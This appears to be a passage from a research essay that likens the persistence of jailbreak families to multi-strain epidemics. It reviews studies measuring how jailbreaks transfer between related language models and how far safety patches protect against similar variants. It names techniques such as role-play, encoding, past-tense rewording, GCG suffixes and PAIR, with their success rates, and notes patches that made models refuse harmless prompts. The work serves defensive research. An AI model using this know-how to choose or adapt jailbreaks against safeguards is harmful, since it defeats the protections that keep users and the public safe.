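Ticks carry many strains of the bacterium that causes Lyme disease between different kinds of animal. *Host adaptation drives genetic diversity in a vector-borne disease system* (2023) describes strains that are common in the animals they are adapted to but also turn up in others. One explanation is that infected ticks keep delivering poorly adapted strains, which then remain at low frequency. Similarly, a developer may keep seeing attempts with a jailbreak it blocked long ago, because the prompt still works on a competitor's system. The jailbreak family would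 look persistent on both systems in a log of attempts, and only success rates would show that it no longer works on one of them.

Researchers have not settled why Lyme bacteria are so diverse. *Host Specialisation, Immune Cross-Reaction and the Composition of Communities* (Adams, Walter and Diuk-Wasser, 2021) includes both host specialization and cross-immunity in one model, since either might help maintain the diversity. Several jailbreak variants may likewise persist because each works on a different kind of language model, or because a patch against one leaves the others working.

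### Hosts that differ from one another

In other recent work, *Multi-strain SIS dynamics with coinfection under host population structure*, Madec, Cinardi and Gjini (2026) model freely mixing hosts divided into classes. The classes may differ in how easily hosts catch an infection, how quickly they clear it and how many contacts they have. Vaccinated and unvaccinated people could be two such classes. The strains again have to be nearly equal.

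The result is one replicator equation for the whole population. At any time, each strain has about the same share of infections in every class, although the total level of infection varies between classes. The payoffs in this equation are averages that depend on the mix of hosts, so changing who is vaccinated can change which strain wins. This case is closer to jailbreaks than the slow-migration case, because everyone draws on the same prompts while the systems remain different.

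If hosts of every class choose their contacts in the same way, the overall R0 is the average of the classes' reproduction numbers, weighted by their shares of contacts. Suppose 90% of contacts are with well-protected hosts, whose reproduction number is 0.5, and 10% are with poorly protected hosts, whose number is 8. The overall R0 is then 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 8 = 1.25, and the infection persists. In the long run, it affects about 30% of the poorly protected hosts and nearly 3% of the well-protected ones. Without the poorly protected hosts, it would die out among the others. If better protection cut the poorly protected hosts' number from 8 to 5, the overall R0 would fall to 0.95 and the infection would disappear from both groups.

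*Metapopulation dynamics of a respiratory disease with infection during travel* (Ghosh, Nadim and colleagues, 2021) shows that without movement between populations, the overall R0 equals the largest local R0. If the two groups in the example above never met, the overall R0 would be 8, and 88% of the poorly protected hosts would have the infection and none of the others would.

Some AI companies defend against jailbreaks much more thoroughly than others, as the test of July 2026 flagship models showed. By analogy with the example, weakly defended systems could keep a jailbreak family in use, supplying prompts for people to try elsewhere. Improving the weakest systems might then reduce attacks on all systems. The analogy is limited, though, because a prompt that fails on every well-defended system does no harm there, however often people try it.

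Differences between hosts can also allow several strains to persist. Li, Gulisija and Carja (2024), in *The evolutionary cost of homophily*, modeled a population whose members prefer to interact within their own social group. When the groups also differed in immunity, each favored a different strain, and the strains could coexist stably. But when Ghosh and colleagues simulated two strains in linked populations, only one persisted in the long run.

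Contact patterns can make one strain dominant for reasons unrelated to immunity. *Host contact dynamics shapes richness and dominance of pathogen strains* (2019) reports simulations in which some hosts had far more contacts than others. These very active hosts reduced the number of strains in circulation and let some strains cause many more cases than equally fit competitors. A researcher who ignored the contacts would wrongly conclude that the dominant strains were better at spreading.

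Jailbreak sharing is also very uneven. One role-play prompt could become far more common than another just because one of the few very active accounts posted it, so its popularity would not show that it was better at escaping patches.

Regular cycles of strains can also arise without cross-immunity. *Epidemic cycling in a multi-strain SIRS epidemic network model* describes two strains that spread through a network of hosts whose immunity fades. The strains cycled both with no cross-immunity and with complete cross-immunity. If old jailbreaks went out of use and came back at regular intervals, patches that lapse could explain the pattern as well as cross-immunity could.

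### When invasion tests give the wrong answer

In a single well-mixed population, if only one of two strains can grow when rare, it replaces the other. But Freire, Gjini and Madec (2026) prove in *Backward bifurcations in spatial replicator models* that when conditions vary from place to place, two strains can coexist stably even though one of them could not have invaded from low numbers.

One simulation places two strains along a line from x = 0 to x = 1. When rare, strain 1 declines at a rate of 0.3 everywhere on the line. Strain 2's growth rate when rare is 0.5 − 2x, which is positive in the first quarter of the line and negative beyond it. Strain 2 always has the advantage in that first quarter. Everywhere else, the more common strain tends to keep the other out.

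Across the whole line, strain 2 can invade and strain 1 can't, so the usual rule predicts that strain 2 will take over. It did when strain 1 started with a 20% share, but both strains survived when strain 1 started at 50%. Without movement, strain 1 needs a share of at least 37.5% to survive at the middle of the line and about 17% at the far end. Starting at 50% put it above the local threshold along more than half the line, and movement from the first quarter was too weak to displace it.

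This kind of coexistence requires each strain to have the local advantage somewhere. Otherwise, one strain wins as usual. Faster movement also removes this coexistence. When Freire and colleagues increased the rate of movement in related simulations, the range of conditions that allowed coexistence shrank and eventually vanished. After that, one strain always excluded the other, and which one survived depended on their starting shares.

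Two strains that coexist also can't necessarily resist a third. Freire and colleagues found stable pairs that made it easier for another strain to invade. The usual rule also failed when they derived the payoffs from a standard epidemic model, so the failure does not depend on payoffs invented to produce it.

These results weaken the case for using pairwise experiments alone to predict which jailbreak variants will last. A prompt's popularity doesn't affect whether it works on a given system, but people find popular prompts more easily and may copy them for that reason. A variant that would never catch on from a few posts could last if it was already widely known. Two variants with the same success rates could then differ in whether they last because one appeared first.

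Faster mixing removes the effect that Freire and colleagues describe, so the effect is probably uncommon among prompts that circulate publicly. It is more plausible in closed groups, like the Discord users who kept their prompts off public sites.

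## Measuring how jailbreaks transfer between related models

A jailbreak family can spread from one language model to another only if some of its variants work on both. How often variants work on both should depend on how much training the models share. Developers of commercial models rarely disclose this, so the clearest evidence comes from researchers who train the models themselves.

### Separate pretraining runs on the same data

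The twin experiment by Chang and colleagues tests the effect of sharing a base model and of sharing pretraining data. Their 150 models have one billion parameters each and form 11,175 pairs. In 75 of these pairs, the models are twins, meaning they share a base model. Another 300 pairs come from separate pretraining runs on the same mixture of data. In the remaining 10,800, both the pretraining runs and the data mixtures differ.

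Each model answered each of 3,212 jailbreak prompts 20 times, and a judge model labeled each answer as a refusal or not. Chang and colleagues then measured the correlation between two models' non-refusal rates across the prompts. A correlation of 1 means the rates rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 means they are unrelated.

Twenty answers give only a rough estimate of each rate, so luck would keep even two identical models from correlating at 1. To correct for this, the researchers estimated each model's reliability, ρ, by comparing its odd-numbered answers with its even-numbered ones. They then divided the raw correlation r by the reliabilities of the two models:

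corrected correlation = r / √(ρ₁ρ₂)

For example, if both reliabilities are 0.94, two identical models would have a raw correlation of about 0.94, which the formula corrects to 1. In the table, a prompt is reliable on a model if it works at least 90% of the time.

| | Same base model | Same data, separate runs | Different data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrected correlation | 0.984 | 0.811 | 0.779 |
| Chance that a prompt reliable on one model is reliable on the other | 75.0% | 60.9% | 58.7% |
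| Chance that one template's lead of 10 to 20 points over another reverses on the other model | 2.2% | 25.3% | 26.6% |

A new pretraining run lowered the correlation by 0.173, and changing the data as well lowered it by only another 0.032. The order of the three correlations was the same for all 25 data mixtures.

Chang and colleagues tried to repeat a pretraining run exactly, training one base model twice more with the same starting weights and data order. After safety training, models from the three runs correlated at 0.844, much closer to the figure for separate runs than to that for twins. Tiny numerical differences between computations had grown during training until the models were vulnerable to somewhat different jailbreaks.

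The data mixture accounted for more of the variation in models' average non-refusal rates (about 49%) than the base model (32%) or the order of the later training examples (19%), although all three estimates are imprecise.

In the epidemic comparison, two products built on one base model with the same safety training are therefore close to being a single host. Repeating the pretraining produces a related but different host, even with the same data. Of 91 templates, the most effective one on a model was also the most effective on its twin in 67% of pairs, but in only 27% of pairs when the second model came from another pretraining run on the same data. If a famous template is no longer the most effective after a company releases a new model, the cause may be the new pretraining run rather than a patch.

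### How different the broken jailbreaks are

The differences between runs are mostly of degree. When two models shared only their data, about 0.2% of prompts worked at least 90% of the time on one model and at most 10% of the time on the other. The figure was about 0.4% when the models did not share data either.

Transfer between separately pretrained models was also far better than chance. About 22% of the prompts were reliable on a typical model, but a prompt that was reliable on one model had a 59% chance of being reliable on a model pretrained on different data.

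Part of this agreement arises because some templates work well on nearly every model and models readily answer some requests. Chang and colleagues could separate these effects for 1,212 prompts that combine 300 harmful requests with the 91 human-written templates. On these prompts, models with different pretraining data correlated at 0.741, but this fell to 0.365 after the researchers subtracted the average effect of each template and each request. Twins still correlated at 0.946 after the subtraction, so they also shared weaknesses to particular combinations of template and request.

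General strength matters more than these particular combinations in whether a family persists, because users can try a strong template with many requests and on many models. Only about 16 prompts (0.5%) worked reliably on all 75 base models after safety training, but one such prompt is enough for a family to reach every model.

### What shared safety data contribute

All 150 models had the same safety training, so the main experiment can't measure how much agreement that training creates. It does show that a shared base model adds a great deal of agreement beyond whatever the training creates.

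Chang and colleagues addressed this in a smaller experiment. They took three base models pretrained on the same mixture and replaced the safety examples used in supervised fine-tuning (110,800 of the 866,138 examples in that stage). The replacements came from five other public datasets and included as many refusals of harmful requests as the originals. They kept preference optimization the same.

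The next table gives the corrected correlations for all the jailbreak prompts and for each of their two sources, WildJailbreak (2,000 prompts) and the human-written templates (1,212 prompts).

| What the two models share | All prompts | WildJailbreak prompts | Human-written templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model and safety data | 0.985 | 0.987 | 0.983 |
| Safety data only | 0.814 | 0.854 | 0.773 |
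| Base model only | 0.558 | 0.390 | 0.821 |
| Neither | 0.470 | 0.339 | 0.684 |

Chang and colleagues predicted that models built on the same base model but trained on different safety data would correlate above 0.811, the average for separate runs in the main experiment. The correlation was only 0.558, so they limit their conclusion about pretraining runs to models that have had the same later training.

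Across all the prompts, sharing safety data increased agreement between models more than sharing a base model did. Compared with sharing neither, sharing the safety data raised the correlation by 0.344, and sharing the base model raised it by 0.088. But on the human-written templates, the base model had the larger effect, raising the correlation by 0.137, compared with 0.089 for the safety data.

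This difference probably arose because the original safety data also drew on WildJailbreak, so even test prompts that did not overlap with the training data came from the same collection. Safety data seem to affect jailbreaks that resemble the training examples most. That would fit cross-immunity, but a correlation doesn't show whether the training made the similar prompts less effective. In fact, models with the replacement data refused more often overall. Chang and colleagues had expected the average non-refusal rate to rise with the replacement data, but it was 25%, against 49% with the original data.

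This smaller experiment used only one replacement for the safety data, and its main comparisons used only one pretraining mixture. Models in the bottom row also shared the same architecture, size, pretraining mixture and preference optimization, so 0.470 doesn't measure how much two companies' models would agree. For a rough idea of that, the 150 models in the main experiment correlated at 0.636 on average with a released version of OLMo 2 1B, which had the same kind of safety training but separate pretraining.

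### Judge errors and small models

The judge missed many refusals. Its labels gave an average non-refusal rate of 52.8% in the main experiment, which Chang and colleagues adjusted to 27.8% after checking a sample of the labels by hand. The counts of reliable prompts above use the judge's labels, so they are probably too high.

Such errors could exaggerate the similarity of twins, because twins often give nearly identical answers and the judge would make the same mistake on both. Two of the researchers therefore labeled 1,200 answers from four models without seeing the judge's labels. The correlation between twins was higher than between models from separate runs by 0.156 using their labels and by 0.203 using the judge's labels for the same answers. The human estimate has a 95% interval from 0.036 to 0.294, so the difference is probably real but could be small.

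The results may not apply to commercial models, which are much larger. The advantage of twins over separate runs was 0.204 at 150 million parameters, 0.211 at 300 million and 0.171 at one billion. These values are too few and too uneven to extrapolate from. Larger experiments are expensive because they need several complete pretraining runs on the same data.

### Similar internal representations

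Angell and colleagues studied larger models but didn't control how developers had trained them. They tested 20 open-weight models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma series, with 500 million to 70 billion parameters. These models form 380 pairs, counting each direction of transfer separately. They combined 33 jailbreak strategies with 313 harmful requests to get 10,329 prompts and collected ten answers to each prompt from every model.

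A judge scored each answer from 0, for a safe or irrelevant answer, to 1, for a fully helpful answer to the harmful request. Angell and colleagues call the average of the ten scores the jailbreak's strength, which shows how reliably the prompt works. They call the highest score its success, which matters more to an attacker who can keep trying. If nine answers score 0 and one scores 1, the strength is 0.1 and the success is 1.

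The researchers compared two models' internal representations using 10,000 harmless prompts. A model represents each prompt as a long list of numbers, which the researchers read about 80% of the way through its layers. Within each model, they linked each prompt to the 100 others with the closest representations. The similarity of two models is the number of links that both have, divided by the number that at least one has. If two models have 100 links each and share 50 of them, the similarity is 50/150, or about 0.33.

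They then tested how well a jailbreak's strength on one model (the source) predicts its success on another (the target). Their measure is the probability that a randomly chosen prompt that succeeds on the target was stronger on the source than a randomly chosen prompt that fails on the target. A value of 0.5 means that strength on the source predicts success on the target no better than chance, and 1 means that every prompt that succeeds on the target was stronger on the source than every prompt that fails.

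Pairs of models with very similar representations never had weak transfer by this measure. Some dissimilar pairs also had strong transfer, so strong transfer doesn't require similarity. The relationship was tighter among models with at least 14 billion parameters, but only six of the 20 models are that large, and three of those are 70-billion-parameter Llama models.

These comparisons can't show that similar representations cause transfer. Models from one series may share pretraining data, safety data or a base model, any of which could make both their representations and their weaknesses similar. The measure also depends only on how prompts are ranked, so it can be high even if few of them succeed on the target model.

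The distillation experiments are stronger evidence because Angell and colleagues changed the models. They trained a Qwen student on a Llama teacher's answers, a Llama student on a Qwen teacher's, and another Qwen student on a Gemma teacher's. To preserve the students' refusal behavior, they included 5,120 of the students' own refusals in the training data.

Similarity rose from 0.28 to 0.42 in the Gemma–Qwen pair and by 0.10 to 0.12 in the other two pairs. Transfer from student to teacher improved in all three pairs, both for the original jailbreaks and for new ones that a program had optimized against the student.

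The experiments show that training a student model on a teacher's harmless answers can cause jailbreaks to transfer from the student to the teacher. They are weaker evidence that the measured similarity causes this transfer, because distillation changes much else about the student, and increases in transfer did not closely track increases in similarity. Angell and colleagues suggest that this mismatch arose because they measured similarity at a single layer. Training the same student on a third model's answers would help show whether the increase in transfer depends on the particular teacher.

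Angell and colleagues conclude that jailbreaks exploit a flaw in how models represent text, not just gaps in safety training. That flaw can't fully explain which jailbreaks work, because the experiment that replaced safety data greatly changed which prompts worked on models with the same base. The two findings are compatible if representations determine which jailbreaks could work on a model and safety data determine which of them it learns to refuse.

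### What fine-tuned copies inherit

Tan, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *One Leak Away*, tested whether a finished chat model's vulnerabilities carry over when a company fine-tunes it for a particular task. They fine-tuned eight chat models on five datasets each, covering general instructions, programming and mathematics. They then attacked the fine-tuned models with adversarial suffixes that a standard program had optimized against the parent models.

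On average, 9% to 40% of the prompts worked on both the parent and its fine-tuned copy, depending on the parent. Suffixes optimized directly against the copies worked 30% to 70% of the time. An attacker with access only to the parent could therefore achieve about a third to just over half of the success possible with full access to the copy. Suffixes from a copy's parent transferred to it better than suffixes from unrelated models.

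In this experiment, both the parents and the copies refused nearly all harmful requests that had no suffix attached. This result helps separate inheritance from the general weakening of refusals that fine-tuning can cause.

Unlike the carry-over rates in the twin experiment, the rates from Tan and colleagues include prompts that failed on the parent. If 50 of 100 prompts worked on a parent and 25 of those 50 also worked on its copy, Tan and colleagues would report 25%, while the carry-over rate would be 50%. The parents had also been through safety training, so the copies could inherit weaknesses from that training as well as from the base model.

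Jailbreaks don't always transfer from a parent model to its fine-tuned versions. *Simulated Ensemble Attack* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found that images optimized to jailbreak a parent model often fail after the whole model has been fine-tuned.

Some less direct evidence suggests that models within a commercial series have similar weaknesses. *Pattern Enhanced Multi-Turn Jailbreaking* (2025) compared success rates across several conversation patterns and categories of harm. For most combinations, the results for different GPT models correlated at around 0.9. Two Llama 2 models also had similar results, but Llama 3 8B was more vulnerable. Averages over whole categories hide differences between individual prompts, so the 0.9 isn't comparable with the correlations in the twin experiment. The correlation also can't show whether the similarity came from shared pretraining, safety data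 or something else.

### Thirty methods on ten models

In 2026, Fang and colleagues reproduced 30 published jailbreak methods and found that their success rates on GPT-5.1 ranged from 0% to 94%. OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B looked much safer, since the average success rate was 9% and half of the methods never worked. But one method worked on it 82% of the time and another 51%.

GPT-5.1 and GPT-OSS-120B also had different weaknesses, although the same company made both. Three methods that package a request in a structured format, such as code, succeeded an average of 65% of the time on GPT-5.1 and 2% on GPT-OSS-120B. The disguise method that worked 94% of the time on GPT-5.1 never worked on GPT-OSS-120B and always worked on Qwen3-14B. A shared developer is therefore a poor proxy for what two models share in their training.

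Twenty of the 30 methods succeeded at least half the time on six or more of the ten models. But not all of this success is transfer, because six of the methods adapt their prompts to the target's answers and may succeed on two models by using completely different variants.

The reproduction also indicates how accurate such success rates are. When Fang and colleagues matched the original test conditions, their results differed from the published rates by 5.7 percentage points on average, and by as much as 20. For five methods, versions based on the paper alone had an average success rate of 66.5%, compared with 86.3% for versions that drew on the original code. A method can therefore seem to have stopped working because someone reimplemented it badly.

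### Building a table of variants by models

A table for measuring transfer has one row for each jailbreak variant and one column for each model. Each cell gives a success rate, measured with the same requests, judge and number of attempts as every other cell. The rows contain only fixed prompts or templates, and methods that adapt to the target belong in a separate table. Each column lists the model's exact version and the test date, because a patch can change the results.

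The example below uses invented success rates. Models 1 and 2 share a base model, and model 3 comes from a separate pretraining run. A variant counts as working if it succeeds at least half the time.

| Variant | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role-play A | 80% | 75% | 10% |
| Role-play B | 60% | 65% | 55% |
| Role-play C | 5% | 10% | 70% |
| Encoding A | 70% | 60% | 65% |
| Encoding B | 10% | 5% | 0% |
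| Encoding C | 55% | 20% | 5% |

Four variants work on model 1. Three of the four also work on model 2, a transfer rate of 75%, and two of the four work on model 3, a rate of 50%.

Each transfer rate should be compared with the share of all variants that work on the target, because otherwise a generally vulnerable target would appear closely related to every source. That share is 50% for both model 2 and model 3. A variant that works on model 1 is therefore more likely than average to work on model 2, but no more or less likely than average to work on model 3. Transfer rates can also depend on direction. Two of the three variants that work on model 3 also work on model 1, so the rate from model 3 to model 1 is 67%, compared with 50% from model 1 to model 3.

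Both families work on all three models, but only two of the six variants do. Tracking a single variant would therefore underestimate how far its family can spread. A useful table lists each variant separately and records its family.

Chance can move a measured success rate across the threshold. With 20 independent attempts and a true success rate of 50%, the measured rate typically differs from the true rate by about 11 percentage points. This is one reason twin models can correlate at 0.984 even though only 75% of the prompts that work reliably on one also work reliably on the other. Researchers should report the noise-corrected correlation alongside the transfer rate.

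To learn why jailbreaks transfer, researchers also need to record each model's base model, safety data, teachers and guard classifier. They can then compare pairs of models that differ in only one of these. If a developer doesn't disclose the base model, researchers may be able to infer it from the jailbreak results. In the twin experiment, Chang and colleagues matched models to their pretraining runs with 98% accuracy using 50 prompts. When the safety data differed, however, accuracy with 50 prompts fell to 14%. With the full set of prompts, all 12 matches were correct, but by small margins.

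Transfer rates can then go into the models of linked populations. In Levins's equation, a family persists if it colonizes new systems faster than developers block it. Suppose people take a working variant from each system to others at a rate of 0.5 a month, and developers block the family on a system at a rate of 0.2 a month. If the chance of transfer is 75%, the colonization rate is 0.375 a month and the family settles at about 47% of systems. If the chance is 30%, the colonization rate is 0.15 a month, which is below the blocking rate, so the family dies out.

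But someone who knows three variants can try them all. If each has an independent 30% chance of working on the new system, at least one will work about 66% of the time. The family then settles at about 39% of systems, even though it would die out if people knew only one variant each. Variety within a family can therefore sustain it without any patch or cross-immunity. The advantage shrinks if the variants tend to fail on the same models, and a table with enough rows from each family would show how often that happens.

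## Measuring how far a patch protects against similar variants

A transfer test compares two models. Measuring cross-immunity takes two tests of the same model, one before a patch and one after it, with the same variants, requests and judge. Researchers can then calculate K, the share of a variant's success that the patch removes:

K = 1 − (success rate after the patch / success rate before it)

K is 1 if the variant stops working after the patch, 0 if the patch makes no difference, and negative if the variant works better. When the patch targets a different variant, K estimates the cross-immunity K(a, b) in the model by Yan and colleagues.

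In the invented example below, a developer patches variant A1. Variant A2 belongs to the same family, and variant B to an unrelated one.

| Variant | Success before | Success after | K |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 (patched) | 60% | 2% | 0.97 |
| A2 (same family) | 50% | 15% | 0.70 |
| B (unrelated) | 40% | 38% | 0.05 |

The 0.97 is the patch's direct effect on its target, and the 0.70 is cross-immunity. With 100 independent attempts per variant before the patch and 100 after, the 95% interval for K would run from about 0.50 to 0.82 for A2 and from −0.34 to 0.33 for B, so the small drop for B could be chance.

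K can also depend on which variant the developer patches. Suppose A1 uses plain role-play and A2 combines role-play with encoding. A patch against A1 has only the role-play to detect, so it may stop both. A patch against A2 may detect the encoding instead, and cut A1's success rate only from 60% to 45%. K is then 0.70 for the patch against A1 and 0.25 for the patch against A2. Most of the epidemic models described earlier assume cross-immunity is the same in both directions, although Gog and Grenfell's allows it to differ.

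### Separating cross-immunity from a general rise in refusals

A patch that makes a model refuse more requests of all kinds lowers the success rate of every jailbreak. K would then be high for A2 even if A2's resemblance to A1 did not contribute to the protection.

Supervised fine-tuning can make attacks less successful but also stop a model from answering most harmless prompts. *AttentionSwitch* (Obidov, Yu and colleagues, 2026) fine-tuned Llama 3.1 on 15 harmful prompts paired with refusals and 15 harmless prompts paired with normal answers. Average success across nine types of attack fell from 12.5% to 1.3%, a K of 0.89, but the share of ordinary harmless prompts that the model answered also fell, from 99.4% to 4.4%.

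Testing an unrelated variant alongside the related one helps to separate the two effects. If the general effect reduces every variant's success by the same proportion, the part of A2's protection that depends on similarity is

s = 1 − (1 − K for A2) / (1 − K for B)

In the invented example, s is 1 − 0.30/0.95, or 0.68, so about two-thirds of A2's protection comes from its similarity to A1. If B had instead fallen from 40% to 16%, its K would be 0.60 and s would be 0.37.

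Researchers also need to test harmless prompts to find out why a patch raises K for unrelated variants. The model may have become overcautious, in which case it will also refuse harmless prompts, or it may have become better at recognizing harmful requests however people disguise them.

The judge can introduce another error. *When Refusal Looks Safe* (2026) reports that guard models, which researchers often use as judges, sometimes label a harmful answer harmless if it opens with a refusal phrase. If a patch teaches a model to open with an apology and then answer anyway, such a judge would overestimate K for every variant.

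### Rapid Response: six strategies patched together

*Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) reports an early experiment on patching from a few examples. The experiment tested six jailbreak strategies on three language models, each behind a guard classifier that screened its inputs. The strategies included ciphers, gradual escalation over several turns, and automated rewording.

The researchers gave the defense as few as one successful example of each strategy. A language model then wrote about 1,000 similar jailbreaks for other harmful requests, and the researchers used these to update the defense. The best of their five methods, fine-tuning the guard classifier, cut the attack success rate by 99.6% on new jailbreaks that used the same strategies and by 93.6% on altered versions, such as a cipher strategy with a different code.

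These figures correspond to K values of 0.996 for the unaltered versions and 0.936 for the altered ones. Although the K values are close, the altered versions kept 6.4% of their original success and the unaltered ones only 0.4%, a sixteenfold difference that an attacker who can make many attempts would notice.

The type of patch also affected how well protection carried over. Text-pattern filters worked well on the original strategies but lost more of their effect on the altered versions than the fine-tuned guard did. A fine-tuned classifier can learn broader features than the specific wording a text pattern matches.

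Overcaution probably doesn't explain the results, because Peng and colleagues set the guard's threshold to keep its refusal rate at the original level, and the guard refused only slightly more ordinary user queries. But those queries rarely resemble a jailbreak, so the guard could have learned to block anything that resembles one.

The researchers patched all six strategies at once, so their results can't determine K between families or even show which examples protected against which altered version. For instance, the altered form of gradual escalation encoded its text, so the cipher examples may have helped to block it. Measuring K between families requires patching one family at a time.

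### Patching one family and testing the others

Obidov and colleagues did this with their own defense, AttentionSwitch. It leaves a model's weights unchanged and learns to strengthen or weaken the outputs of a fifth of the model's attention heads, the components that move information between parts of a text. They tested it on five open-weight models with 7 to 27 billion parameters.

Each patch used 15 harmful and 15 harmless prompts. In one set of experiments, the harmful prompts were all plain requests, all jailbreaks written by people, or all adversarial suffixes made with an optimization program called GCG. The researchers tested each patched model on 235 new prompts from each of nine types. The nine types included five other kinds of optimized strings and PAIR, a method in which one language model keeps rewording a request to get past another.

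Training on plain requests alone gave an average rejection rate of 96.44%, almost the same as the 96.58% from training on all three types. The unpatched models rejected 71.2%. The table shows K for each patch, calculated from the average success rates across the five models.

| Attack tested | Success before | K after training on plain requests | K after training on human-written jailbreaks | K after training on GCG suffixes |
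|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain requests | 10% | 0.93 | 0.98 | 0.90 |
| Human-written jailbreaks | 43% | 0.87 | 0.97 | 0.85 |
| GCG suffixes | 30% | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.94 |
| Five other optimized strings | 25% | 0.88 | 0.92 | 0.93 |
| PAIR | 51% | 0.88 | 0.97 | 0.85 |

Every value is at least 0.85, so most of the protection does not depend on similarity. Even a patch trained on plain requests, with no jailbreaks, cut each jailbreak type's success rate by 85% to 88%. Overcaution explains little of this reduction. After the patch, the models still answered 98.5% of ordinary harmless prompts, compared with 99.1% before. They refused 10.3% of harmless prompts that look harmful, up from 8.6%.

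The patch also helped Vicuna, one of the models, which already rejected 99.6% of plain requests. Training it on 15 such requests cut the success rate of human-written jailbreaks from 47% to 3%. The patch seems to have stopped most of these jailbreaks from suppressing the model's existing tendency to refuse.

Similarity has a smaller effect on top of this general one. The patch trained on GCG suffixes gave a K of 0.93 for other optimized strings but 0.85 for human-written jailbreaks and PAIR. The patch trained on plain requests protected against all three types about equally, so the gap isn't simply because the last two are harder to block. By the formula above, s is about 0.55, meaning similarity removed just over half of the attack success that remained after the general effect. The same pattern between optimized strings and human-written jailbreaks appeared on four of the five models but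 was reversed on Gemma 3.

Protection was also asymmetric. Training on human-written jailbreaks gave a K of 0.92 for GCG suffixes, while training on GCG suffixes gave only 0.85 for human-written jailbreaks. Training on human-written prompts may protect more broadly because they are more varied than strings from a single program. Each patch used only 15 harmful examples, so a different sample might change the gap.

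Averaging over models hides some very uncertain values. One kind of optimized string worked on Llama 3.1 in only six of 235 attempts before any patch, and in five after training on plain requests. That gives a K of 0.17, which would have changed considerably if one more or one fewer attempt had succeeded. Researchers can learn little about cross-immunity from variants that rarely worked before the patch.

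### When attackers respond to the patch

These K values come from attacks that were not tailored to the patched model. Obidov and colleagues also ran GCG and PAIR directly against models patched with plain requests, so the attacks could adapt to the defense. K fell from 0.85 to 0.64 for GCG and from 0.88 to 0.64 for PAIR.

Both methods therefore kept about 36% of their original success, compared with 12% to 15% in the earlier tests. The 36% figure is more relevant to whether a family persists, because the hypothesis is about attackers who reword a prompt after a patch. The earlier tests are a better guide to how well old prompts will work if people keep copying them unchanged.

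### A patch aimed at one weakness

*ASGuard* (Park, Park and Kang, 2025) patched a much narrower weakness. Models trained to refuse a request in the present tense often answer the same request when it is put in the past tense, perhaps because it then resembles a question about history. The researchers identified attention heads involved in this failure, temporarily weakened their effect, and fine-tuned the model to refuse past-tense requests.

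On Llama 3.1, the patch against past-tense requests cut their success from 42% to 8%, a K of 0.81. It also cut the success of GCG suffixes, which are strings of unusual characters, from 15% to 1% (K = 0.93), and that of LogiBreak, which disguises requests as formal logic, from 30% to 15% (K = 0.50). The patch protected better against GCG suffixes than against its own target, which would be odd if cross-immunity depended on similarity.

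Overcaution could account for much of this. The patched model refused 66.8% of harmless prompts that look harmful, up from 28.9%, which means it answered 53% fewer of them. That is slightly more than the 50% drop for LogiBreak, so the LogiBreak result is no evidence of cross-immunity. The larger drop for suffixes needs another explanation, perhaps that any change to the model disrupts them.

*Snare* (2026) reports that a defense designed for adversarial suffixes also gave some protection against other kinds of jailbreak. Without testing the defense on harmless prompts and unrelated variants for comparison, we can't tell whether such protection comes from similarity between the attacks or from a general effect of the defense.

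K also depends on the patching method. Obidov and colleagues trained five defenses on the same 30 examples, drawn from all three types. On DeepSeek 7B, K across the nine attack types ranged from 0.01 for ASGuard to 0.98 for ordinary fine-tuning, which again left the model refusing most harmless prompts. K values are therefore specific to a patching method and a model, and a developer who changes methods would have to measure them again.

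Some patches make jailbreaks more effective, as the comparison with dengue suggested they might. When Obidov and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 with LoRA, which trains only a small set of added weights, average attack success rose from 12.5% to 20.8%, a K of −0.66. Human-written jailbreaks became much less effective, but most optimized strings and even plain requests worked more often. The model's score on a multiple-choice knowledge test also fell to about the level of guessing, so the patch had probably damaged the model in general. More specific harm is also possible, since *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) reports that training against one threat can make a model more vulnerable to another that needs the opposite response.

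### More varied training examples

If most protection is general, adding new kinds of jailbreak to the training data should also help against kinds that are not in the data. Cao, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Reasoned Safety Alignment* while training models to summarize their intended answer and check whether it is safe before replying.

They trained one version of Qwen 2.5 7B on 63,000 examples from the WildJailbreak dataset alone. Another version had about 80,000 examples, including jailbreaks made with PAIR and two other methods. One of these uses persuasion and the other varies human-written templates. Comparing the two versions shows how much the extra training added:

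| Attack method | In the extra training data? | Success with WildJailbreak data only | Success with the extra data | K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR | Yes | 54% | 28% | 0.48 |
| TAP | No | 26% | 14% | 0.44 |
| ReNeLLM | No | 26% | 15% | 0.41 |

TAP and ReNeLLM, the two unseen methods, lost nearly as large a share of their success as PAIR did. However, *Jailbreak to Protect* (2026) explains that TAP extends PAIR by searching several lines of rewording at once, so it is not entirely new. ReNeLLM, which rewrites requests and places them inside other tasks, is a better test of broad protection, though it also uses a language model to reword them.

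The larger version had about 17,000 more examples, so some of the improvement may come from the number of examples instead of their variety. Training both versions on the same number of examples would settle this. Overcaution is a less likely explanation, since the fully trained model answered slightly more of the harmless test prompts than the original Qwen model.

K also varied proportionally less between judges than the success rate did. When Cao and colleagues scored the same answers with three judges, ReNeLLM's success rate before the extra training ranged from 7% to 26%, while K ranged from 0.38 to 0.57. Errors that affect both tests in the same proportion cancel out when one rate is divided by the other.

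### Does protection fade with distance?

The cross-immunity hypothesis requires K to decline as variants become less similar. Whether K declines depends partly on how we define similarity, since two jailbreaks can differ in wording, in the weakness they exploit, or in how a model represents them internally.

Small changes in wording can defeat refusal training. *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?* (2024) found that putting a request in the past tense was enough to get past many leading models. The future tense was less effective, although it changes the request by about as much. *Does Safety Training of LLMs Generalize to Semantically Related Natural Prompts?* (Addepalli, Yerram and Suggala, 2024) found that even ordinary-sounding questions related to a refused request could get harmful answers from GPT-4.

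According to *Which Words a Model Fears* (2026), replacing the single word most strongly associated with refusal made small open-weight models refuse fewer harmful prompts. But the answers became only slightly more harmful, so a drop in refusals can overstate how much protection a rewording removes.

These findings compare different wordings on the same model, not the same wording before and after a patch, so K can't be calculated from them. In *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026) compared models before and after refusal training, but they tested harmless prompts instead of jailbreaks. They removed the harmful part of each harmful request in the training data, leaving harmless prompts with similar wording. They then reworded these prompts in three steps, each less similar to the original. The table shows refusal rates for these prompts on a version of Llama 3 with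 its safety training removed.

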